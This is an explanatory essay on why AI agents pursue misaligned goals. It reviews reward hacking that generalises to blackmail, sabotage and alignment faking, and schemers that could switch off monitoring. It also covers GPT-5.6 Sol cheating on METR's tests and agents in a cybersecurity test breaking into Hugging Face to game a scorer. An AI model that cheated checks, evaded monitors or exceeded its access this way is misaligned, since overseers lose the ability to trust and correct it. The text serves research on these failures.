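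It is hard to tell how common the failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified them by reading the logs and published selected examples without overall failure rates. They describe the failures as systematic, while *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for follow-up work, says models "occasionally" flip into pursuing one objective. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually don't recover after flipping. Newer models may well do better, as they did in Menon and colleagues' version of the investment test.

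The experiment also didn't test agents designed to be homeostatic, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose described bounded needs to models that other companies had trained in other ways. It shows that a model can understand what "enough" means, act on it for dozens of steps, and then stop doing so. Writing a limit into the instructions is therefore a weaker safeguard than a short test might suggest.

### Giving an AI what it already wants

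Developers could find out what an existing agent wants and provide it, instead of designing an agent to be content with enough. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposed this in 2026 and compared such preferences to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person, and most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

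The main candidate is a desire for high scores. Suppose a model wants a grader to give its work full marks but doesn't care whether this affects any later version of the model. Developers can easily give it full marks. If they instead punish the model each time they catch it cheating, it may still want full marks and get better at hiding how it cheats.

Developers first look for a benefit that is easy to provide and that the AI values about as much as a gamble with a 99% chance of the easily provided benefit it wants most and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. They repeat this on different tasks and honor every offer. Once the AI is in use, they give it this benefit after each task unless they catch it undermining their control. They can add a small bonus for good work.

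An AI whose preferences are all cheap to satisfy then has little to gain from rebellion and a lot to lose. In theory, it should rebel only if its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If it is 90% confident, it needs a chance of success above about 89%. If it is only 50% confident, it needs a chance above 49.5%, so breaking a promise to it could make rebellion more likely. The capped maximiser's concern with certainty helps the developers here, because an AI that already has nearly everything it wants should be reluctant to gamble with it.

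An AI that no longer worries about its score might also pay more attention to doing the job well, which matters most when people can't easily check the work. A clinic agent assured of a good score would have less reason to falsify records, and any real concern for patients would influence its actions more.

The author thinks the biggest current obstacle is finding out what an AI wants. A model may not believe the offer is real, or may think admitting what it wants would count against it. In two informal trials, the author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed $50 charity donation and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it most wanted. The model denied having such preferences both times. It reluctantly took the donation in one trial and refused to choose in the other. Two trials can't establish whether the denials were accurate.

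Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about insatiable drives also applies to the proposal. If 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is a desire for long-term power, satisfying the 90% leaves the desire for power with nearly all the influence over the AI's behavior. The author accepts this, though the satisfied 90% would still make the AI more afraid of being caught. Before starting, developers would need to be fairly confident that the AI had no desire for long-term power, and the procedure can't give them that confidence.

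The AI might also become lazy, since its desire for marks may have kept it working after its program failed a tenth test. Some people who commented on drafts of the proposal couldn't see why the AI would become less useful, while others thought it almost certainly would. The author thinks a little extra training could restore the AI's effort, but it might also teach the AI to want more than developers can easily provide.

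For these reasons, the author mainly has in mind AI systems that largely want to help and can't yet overpower their developers, but whose desire for high scores makes their safety research careless. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control, even if all its preferences took little to satisfy.

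## Whether training makes one drive dominate

Giving an AI the high scores it wants helps only if wanting them remains one of several drives. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lack this balance of drives unless someone invents a way to create it. He expects such an ASI to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its aims, without caring whether anyone lives or dies.

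### Two sources of competence

An AI that ran a company for years, or founded a new science, couldn't be choosing its actions at random. Something must lead it to the rare actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two things can do this in practice. One is imitation, where a system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other he calls *consequentialism*, where a system has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. (In ethics the word names a theory of right and wrong, but here it means a way of choosing.)

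A system that imitates people picks up their restraint along with their skill. Search adds no restraint, because it looks for whatever scores highest. Byrnes says it turns even mild aims into ruthless ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to make her as likely as possible to be happy, perhaps by drugging her, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". A clinic agent that had learned from good receptionists would apologise to a patient it had kept waiting. An agent that searched for ways to reduce complaints might find that discarding the complaint forms worked better.

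Byrnes accepts that today's language models aren't ruthless. He thinks they get nearly all their abilities from pre-training, which is imitation, and that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. People invented science, technology and industry with the same brains they had in the Stone Age and nobody to teach them, which Byrnes credits to reinforcement learning and planning in the brain. He concludes that one of two things will happen. Either language models will keep relying on imitation and never become superintelligent, and researchers will eventually turn to another design, or someone will change language models to use the full power of search. He expects the first, but thinks both lead to ruthlessness.

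In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes explains the limit with a thought experiment. He imagines millions of language models spending the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a simulated world, and asks whether they could build one new science on top of another, as people did. They would have to keep learning, and they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes argues, their mistakes would accumulate until the process failed, so they would have to keep what worked. Over the centuries, what they had learned from people would become an ever smaller part of their training, until the test of what works shaped nearly everything they did.

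### Whether humanlike motives could survive

Suppose each century in the box adds as much training as the models had at the start. After 99 centuries, human writing makes up 1% of the total. One commenter suggested repeating the training that gives a model its character, so that its share never shrinks toward zero. If a tenth of each century's training were character training, its share would stay close to a tenth however long the box stayed closed. But that wouldn't necessarily give the character a tenth of the control over what the models do. They might learn to describe themselves as kind while learning from the other nine-tenths how to get what they want.

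The same commenter thought character training would more likely than not keep AI systems decent, but was less confident about superintelligent ones. People get better at pursuing goals all their lives, and they often notice when a goal no longer serves the reason they took it up. A surgeon who wants to operate faster may slow down when she sees patients returning with complications. Her existing values guide what she learns, and an AI's values might do the same.

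Another commenter asked why a model couldn't learn from people how to search, along with the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating what someone knows after a month of studying a subject, but not at imitating how the person learned it. A model that had read the diaries of a thousand people learning a branch of mathematics would learn the mathematics, and their usual mistakes, without learning how to invent a new branch. If so, that ability would have to come from some other kind of training, which needn't bring human restraint with it.

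Anthropic's *Persona selection model* shares Amodei's view that models take on characters from human writing, but leaves open whether post-training also gives them goals that don't belong to any character. Anthropic also worries that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like these characters, and says the scale of such training grew substantially during 2025.

Developers might also reward restraint directly. One commenter expected them to use a mixture of rewards, some from AI judges that are as capable as the agent and look for deception. Similar incentives seem to have made many people truly trustworthy, since those who seemed trustworthy made better allies. Byrnes answers that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for an honest one and can also cheat when that would benefit it. He therefore thinks the rewards will at best favour neither agent, and will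 more probably favour the ruthless one.

That reply assumes that pretending takes no effort. Suppose an honest clinic agent earns 100 points a week, and a ruthless one loses 2 points by spending time working out when it can safely cheat. If it never can, it behaves like the honest agent and earns 98, so training favours honesty. If it can gain 10 points by cheating unnoticed, it earns 108, and training favours the ruthless agent. Training therefore favours honesty only while an agent would gain less from cheating than it loses by looking for chances to cheat.

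The two disagree about which way this will go as AI systems improve. The commenter thinks overseers will improve too, and points out that they can examine an AI's internal workings, which nobody can do with a friend. Byrnes thinks pretence is easy for anyone who doesn't mind lying. He also doubts that examining an AI would help much, because if developers found an AI scheming and trained a new one the same way, they would get the same result. If they instead trained the AI against whatever revealed the scheming, he thinks it would learn to hide its thoughts.

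People are a difficult case for Byrnes's argument, because they search for what works but mostly aren't ruthless. He attributes their lack of ruthlessness to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks an equivalent for AI probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to build it. His conclusion therefore applies to AI built with current methods, and would no longer hold if someone designed a good enough reward system.

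Even a ruthless agent could have several drives. Byrnes argues that agents will lose the restraints that training didn't reward, but this could happen without all their drives merging into one.

When the same commenter asked what would change his mind, Byrnes listed three results that could confuse him, though he said being confused was weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused by a model trained entirely by reinforcement learning, with no human writing, that still wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning had gone so far that the model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language, yet the model remained decent. He might be confused if reinforcement learning gave models abilities they would have essentially no chance of showing after pre-training alone.

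### Three motives that earn the same reward

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the *behavioural selection model*, which leaves open which motive will win. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the pair, explains how it works. Training keeps whatever leads a model to act in ways that training rewards. To predict a model's motives, researchers should therefore ask which motives would cause actions that get those same motives kept. Three kinds do equally well:

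- *Fitness-seekers* want reward for its own sake, or want to be the motive that training keeps.
- *Schemers* have some other long-term aim. They do what training rewards because this gets them into use, where they will have more power to pursue it.
- *Kludges* pursue a collection of proxies that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing a test's expected answers into a program.

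All three would cheat in training if cheating earned the most reward. Suppose the clinic trains its agent on a score that rewards double-booking. Afterwards it puts the agent to work and stops scoring it:

| Motive | Why the agent double-books in training | What it may do once scoring stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Double-booking raises its score | Lose interest in the calendar, or look for a way to be scored again |
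| Schemer | A high score gets it put to work | Quietly turn off the clinic's monitoring |
| Kludge | It has a drive to double-book | Carry on double-booking |

The first two come close to having one objective, while the kludge is a bundle of drives. Which one is favoured depends on the training. If the agent meets the same few booking problems again and again, a handful of habits will work as well as thinking about the score, and take less effort. If its developers keep changing the software and the scoring rules, those habits will often fail, and an agent that works out what is currently being scored will do better. Scheming requires more, because the agent must care about something beyond training and understand that behaving well now will help it later. But almost any long-term aim gives it the same reason to behave well, so training doesn't have to produce a particular one.

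The difference matters most when an agent gets options it never had in training. According to the follow-up, a competent reward-seeker would have a reason to look for new ways of getting reward, whereas a kludge would be unlikely to try a strategy very different from those it had practised.

The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which may be the main cause of those motives. Culture, like evolution, strongly shapes people's motives, and the follow-up predicts that AI systems will influence one another in a similar way once they can remember more and communicate better. A motive that training selected might therefore change after training ends.

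### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Amodei appears to have had this study in mind when he wrote that Claude had decided it was a "bad person". According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models went on to fake agreement with their training, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, giving the models permission to cheat worked most reliably.

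Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and instructions that hinted at ways to cheat. They then put it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misconduct. In another, it was a trading assistant that could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to give the model a larger role.

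Jose and Stastny combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. In five training runs without any remedy, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and their misconduct rose as they began to cheat. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the instructions said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour, the models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

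Models that had learned to cheat in the same tasks therefore behaved differently elsewhere, depending on what they had been told about cheating. This supports the behavioural selection model's central claim that different motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A dominant desire for high marks can't easily explain the result, because framing a colleague earned no marks. A narrow habit of cheating on programs wouldn't explain it either. Jose and Stastny think pre-training had already linked cheating with bad conduct in general, so learning to cheat brought out other bad conduct.

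They also tried to break this link beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct was worse in all four runs, which scored between 0.37 and 0.55, than in any run without the documents.

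Another set of documents associated cheating models with judging right and wrong by consequences, a link the original model didn't seem to have. This time, the model did give more answers based on consequences after it learned to cheat. Training on documents could apparently create a new link more easily than override an old one. This is a problem for the idea of preserving an AI's character by repeating its character training, since a model can give the right answers without those answers determining what it learns next. However, Jose and Stastny used one model and far less training of this kind than a large company probably would.

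The evidence that changing the instructions helps is also mixed. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it.

### When cheating changes the measurement

By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make its abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate its *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR normally counts cheating as failure (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*), which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave about 71 hours. Counting them as successes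 gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. But a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge might all have cheated on these tasks, so the figures give little evidence of why the model cheated. Redwood Research suggests a mixed motive, since its proposal describes an AI that is helpful but also seeks high scores and calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation".

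### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first reported that they did it to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the roughly 700 agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. Many agents were already confident that their task was one of these and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway.

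Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Another agent's assignment was the motive for 25, and 21 wanted to help their peers; an agent could have several motives. METR used AI systems to sort the agents' reasoning and didn't have time to check the results closely, so the gap between 97 and 89 is too small to show which motive mattered more. METR's view that the scorer came first also rests on what the agents wrote about their plans.

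Much of this looks like the pursuit of one dominant goal. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. One considered an experiment on the scorer that might have helped the others, then dropped it because the risk to its own result was too high. The agents already had answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they were trying to satisfy that check. They were acting on their own idea of how they would be scored, as a fitness-seeker would.

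Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the rest could learn from them. Some had little to lose, because they thought they had already disqualified themselves. One reasoned that its own utility might be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that wanted as many agents as possible to pass might also volunteer. If it had a 5% chance of passing, and its sacrifice would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, it would give up 0.05 expected passes to gain 3.

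One agent's reasoning is harder to explain by a single goal. It promised to run such an experiment because "We should obey collective", then tried to put it off for two hours. It wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness was a reason to go ahead. It appears to have decided to go ahead. This reads like a conflict between drives, though a model's written reasoning may not show what determines its choice.

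The interest in cheating might also have been a drive that scoring triggers. In the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to tamper with records of their actions always said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But all of these agents expected a score, so we can't tell from the incident how they would have behaved without one. They may also have been repeating something they had practised. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If cheating together earned reward in training, a kludge of drives could have produced some of the behaviour that otherwise looks like a new plan for getting reward. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.

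The agents clearly influenced one another. Soon after one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the main message board who were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. But much of this influence could have come through information, which would also change the plans of an agent with a fixed goal. Pressure on agents who were reluctant to sacrifice themselves is better evidence that contact changed the agents' priorities.

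Many agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered the others, so contact doesn't seem to have created the original motive. Contact probably made the attack larger and gave some agents a new reason to take part. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such motives can change while AI systems are in use, as instances share information with each other. An agent that starts out wanting a high score for itself might end up working for the group's long-term aims.

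METR wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind serious incidents like this one and how training and use produced those motives. For this incident, they could test the same model on impossible tasks, alone and in groups, with and without a score. If agents working alone cheated only when they expected a score, that would point to a drive that scoring triggers. If agents in groups gave up their own chances only after others pressed them to, without giving them new information, that would point to group influence.

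## Whether more capable models fail consistently or at random

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face went wrong in much the same direction, whether each had one objective or several drives. But some researchers expect that in most failures, capable AI systems won't be pursuing anything in particular.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compare such failures to industrial accidents. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that runs a nuclear power plant, starts reading French poetry, loses track of its job and causes a meltdown. The meltdown was not its goal, and on another day it might have run the plant well.

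Random and consistent failures need different remedies. If a clinic's booking agent loses a random booking each week, a second copy of the agent that checks the calendar will probably catch most of the losses. If the agent always loses the bookings of patients who complain, the second copy may share the fault and see nothing wrong.

### A survey of impressions

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, proposed in 2023 that intelligence brings inconsistency, and called this the "hot mess theory". He observed that people seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they keep changing their goals and undermining their own plans. To test the idea, he had four people list 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing what he hoped to find.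 Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

This is weak evidence. The eleven raters all knew Sohl-Dickstein and had similar research backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question combined three things: how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A large company might balance a hundred aims efficiently and still seem incoherent to someone who expects it to have one. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may call a clever entity incoherent only because they don't understand its plans.

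Even if the raters were right, a less coherent entity could be more effective. People, for example, are inconsistent but still decide what happens to gorillas. Suppose one agent has 10 units of ability and directs 90% of it at a single aim, while another has 100 units and directs only half of it at one. The first applies 9 units to its aim and the second applies 50.

### Splitting an error in two

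Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistency by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into *bias* and *variance*. Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average.

Error = bias² + variance

Their *error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, and 1 if all its error comes from random variation. This has little to do with the kind of coherence that requires choices to fit one ranking. An agent that repeated the same cycle of bad trades in every run would have an error-incoherence of 0, even though no single ranking could fit its choices.

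The programming tasks give the simplest version. A model's code either passes a test, which counts as 1, or fails it, which counts as 0. If the code passes in a fraction *p* of the attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so on a single test the error-incoherence is just the pass rate:

| Attempts that pass, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
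|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 29 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 97% |

Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that another attempt would fix a failure picked at random. Models with the same pass rate can differ on this measure. For example, a model that always passes 90 tests out of 100 and always fails the other ten has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each of the 100 tests nine times out of ten has an error-incoherence of 90%.

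Multiple-choice questions need other formulas, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. Hägele and colleagues tried several and found similar patterns.

### Longer attempts and less consistent errors

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all available by the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about an AI's attitudes to matters such as its own survival. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

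Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned on average and found that error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. It also rose on programming problems as the number of actions grew. In one example, picked for its high variability, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every attempt. A model with a firm preference for survival, and no reason to hide it, would presumably have answered more consistently.

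Difficulty might explain the whole pattern, because models reason longer about harder questions. One reader therefore called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes but don't make a wrong goal more common. The result wasn't guaranteed, though, because the measure counts any consistent error as bias, including a mistake repeated for lack of knowledge. On the science questions, bias also rose with reasoning length, but variance rose faster.

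Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although its average accuracy was similar. This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Another critic suggested that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions. A model may also reason for longer because it is already confused.

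The researchers' own results give some reason to doubt that length is the cause. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They think the extra budget may help models find and correct mistakes.

Small mistakes can add up if nothing corrects them. Suppose the clinic's agent takes 100 steps to rearrange next week's calendar and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and it never fixes any, it has a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and the errors will come in different places each time.

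Averaging several attempts reduces variance. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.06, averaging six attempts cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 60% to 20%. The clinic could compare six draft calendars this way before using one, but it couldn't do the same with messages that have already told a patient to stay at home.

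### What happens in larger models

The effect of model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When the comparison was repeated with two other families, errors on the hardest questions also became less consistent with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

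A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, can rise even as its total error falls sharply. Suppose scaling up a model reduces its squared bias from 0.30 to 0.04 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.06. Its total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, which makes it more reliable by any ordinary standard, but its error-incoherence rises from 25% to 60%.

Critics objected that the paper's summary overemphasized the cases where error-incoherence rose. For example, it fell with size for Gemma 3 on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. One author replied that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise with intelligence. But one is the survey of impressions and the other involves very small networks, so neither is a good guide to large language models. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent and conclude only that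 greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model isn't an optimiser by nature, so training has to teach it both to pursue a goal effectively and to pursue the right goal. They wanted to know which it learns first.

The researchers built a small test in which the goal was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. They recorded 20,000 routes taken by a simple program that moved downhill towards that point in steps of fixed size. They then trained networks with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step. After training, each network took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, with each step starting where the last one ended.

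Here bias measures how far the average end point is from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measures how widely the end points scatter. Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they became reliable at reaching it.

The networks may have had less of a goal than that reading implies. A small network that stops halfway down the bowl has a large bias because it failed to follow the route, not because it prefers the place where it stopped. Critics distinguished this lack of ability from an inclination towards something else. The scatter also wasn't random in the usual sense. The networks always took the step they rated most likely, so the same starting point would lead to the same miss every time, and the variance came from differences between starting points.

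The training examples also contained only the correct goal. A clinic agent trained to fill appointment slots, by contrast, can get a perfect score while pursuing the wrong goal. The experiment therefore can't show whether such an agent would become good at filling slots before it learned to help patients.

Hägele and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect inconsistency: only a vanishingly small share of all possible systems optimise a fixed goal. Systems that write grammatical English are a vanishingly small share too, yet training routinely produces them. A co-author accepted this comparison and said the point was that every such property takes work to produce. AI companies are already doing a great deal of work to make agents succeed at long tasks. The co-author answered that the companies are reducing total error and have little reason to care how it divides into bias and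 variance. That may be right, but an agent that rarely fails at long tasks must have both low bias and low variance.

### Whether scattered errors rule out a goal

Many of the objections concern the word "incoherence". *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures* points out that coherence has several meanings, of which *The Hot Mess of AI* studied only one, and welcomes an author's suggestion of a narrower label, something like "cross-sample error-consistency". Hägele and colleagues later changed their term to "error-incoherence", but the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR uses the older word.

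The new label is better, but consistent errors are still not the same as a wrong goal. The vision model that detected foliage instead of insects would make the same mistake on the same photograph every time, and a program that answered "B" to every question would make perfectly consistent errors, but neither would have a goal.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose the clinic's agent is determined to fill slots. In one run it double-books Monday, in another it invites healthy patients on Tuesday, and in a third it logs missed visits as attended. Comparing the three calendars booking by booking would show a lot of variation, even though the agent had the same aim each time. To catch this, the clinic should also check whether each mistake raised or lowered the number of filled slots. If the agent made twelve mistakes in 30 runs, all with different bookings, and eleven of them raised the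 number, chance would be a poor explanation. If mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower it, at least eleven of twelve would raise it only about 0.3% of the time.

Some of the measured variance may also come from a bundle of drives. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 attempts used ten sets of worked examples, with three attempts per set. A model whose answer depended on which examples it had just read would show high variance, even if it responded consistently to each set. So would the clinic agent that behaves differently at night, if the clinic pooled results from its day and night shifts. Variance across contexts is therefore some evidence against a single objective pursued competently, but it doesn't show that the behaviour serves no drive.

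A critic asked whether anyone should feel safer with a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose squared bias is 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is 99.9%, but it hardly ever fails. A co-author said yes, because any unwanted goal the model pursued would differ from one occasion to the next, so plans that need the same goal across many copies or many weeks would tend to fail. A reader who defended the paper added that an AI with great general ability and one wrong goal should fail consistently, so scattered failures are evidence against that view of AI.

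This argument is fair for models whose failures people can see, but weaker for a schemer, which behaves well until it has a chance to gain power. The author said a schemer would show up as bias because it consistently brings about a result nobody wanted. It would show up that way only in tests where it acted on its aim. Until then, the tests would record only its honest mistakes, which might be as scattered as any other model's.

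Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic's reliance on filled slots contributes a squared bias of 0.05 that greater capability doesn't remove. If the agent's variance falls from 0.10 to 0.01, its error-incoherence drops from 67% to 17%, and most of the remaining error comes from the clinic's measure.

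For this reason, the paper recommends relatively more research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals. It also predicts that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, a much stronger claim than the experiments can support. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* takes the measurements seriously but denies that the paper's conclusion for governance follows from them. The revised blog post more carefully describes the results as one piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents.

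### Stated preferences that fit a ranking

An earlier study seems to suggest the opposite. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models' choices fit a single utility function better than smaller models' do.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AI systems. They gave a model two outcomes at a time and required it to reply "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a sample and tested whether a fitted utility function could predict choices that weren't used to fit it.

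The function allows for some randomness. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If poverty reduction is 1 point above the kayak and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose poverty reduction 84% of the time.

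Across 23 models, the predictions became more accurate as general capability rose. The largest models had preference cycles in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. In scenarios with two steps, they tended to value the first step according to where it was likely to lead.

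The link between stated preferences and action was weaker. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but an agent that reliably maximised its stated utilities would nearly always do so.

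### How much depends on the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings held up under superficial changes to the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, and put the questions after long software-engineering records. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

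The order of the options mattered more. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first. In either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that always choosing "A" reflects indifference when the model has to pick one option. Averaging over the two orders made the utility functions fit much better.

A model with a preferential gap would give the same answers as an indifferent one. Distinguishing them would require adding a small amount to the $3,000. An indifferent model should then take the money in both orders, while a model with a gap might keep choosing "A". The increase to $10,000 is too large to distinguish them. Forcing a choice can also make a ranking look more complete than it is.

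Such stable rankings can coexist with Trhlik and colleagues' later finding that exchange rates change with the task, because a small shift in utility can change an exchange rate a lot. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of saving *N* lives in a country as *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, and they report that GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. If *a* is 0.5 for both countries, that ratio means *b* is 1.15 higher for Japan. If a different task reduces the difference to 0.70, the ratio falls to about four to one. On a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3, a shift of 0.45 may hardly disturb the ranking of 500 outcomes, but it more than halves the exchange rate.

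The models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier. In Trhlik and colleagues' tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was very sensitive to the setting, so better models may have more orderly preferences within one setting but different exchange rates in another.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies can describe the same answers in opposite ways. Suppose a model chooses poverty reduction over the kayak in 70% of its attempts. Mazeika and colleagues can fit a utility function to this preference because their function allows for randomness, which they average out to find the underlying ranking. If a test counted poverty reduction as the right answer and scored each choice as a pass or a fail, the other study's formula for programming tasks would give an error-incoherence of 70%, meaning that randomness causes 70% of the model's error.

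They also give models different tasks. Stating a choice takes one letter, and no answer is wrong. A programming problem can take dozens of actions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the rest. A model could therefore have consistent preferences and still make inconsistent mistakes. The clinic's agent, for example, might prefer short waits to a full calendar every time the manager asks, but lose a different patient's booking each time it rearranges the week.

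Mazeika and colleagues' test with software-engineering records suggests that a model's ranking of outcomes can stay stable after it reads a lot of irrelevant text. Keeping to that ranking while carrying out a long task is harder. In the investment simulations, some models kept buying the wrong stocks after their goal had changed. An agent could start such a task with a clear ranking and, a hundred steps later, be doing something near the bottom of it.
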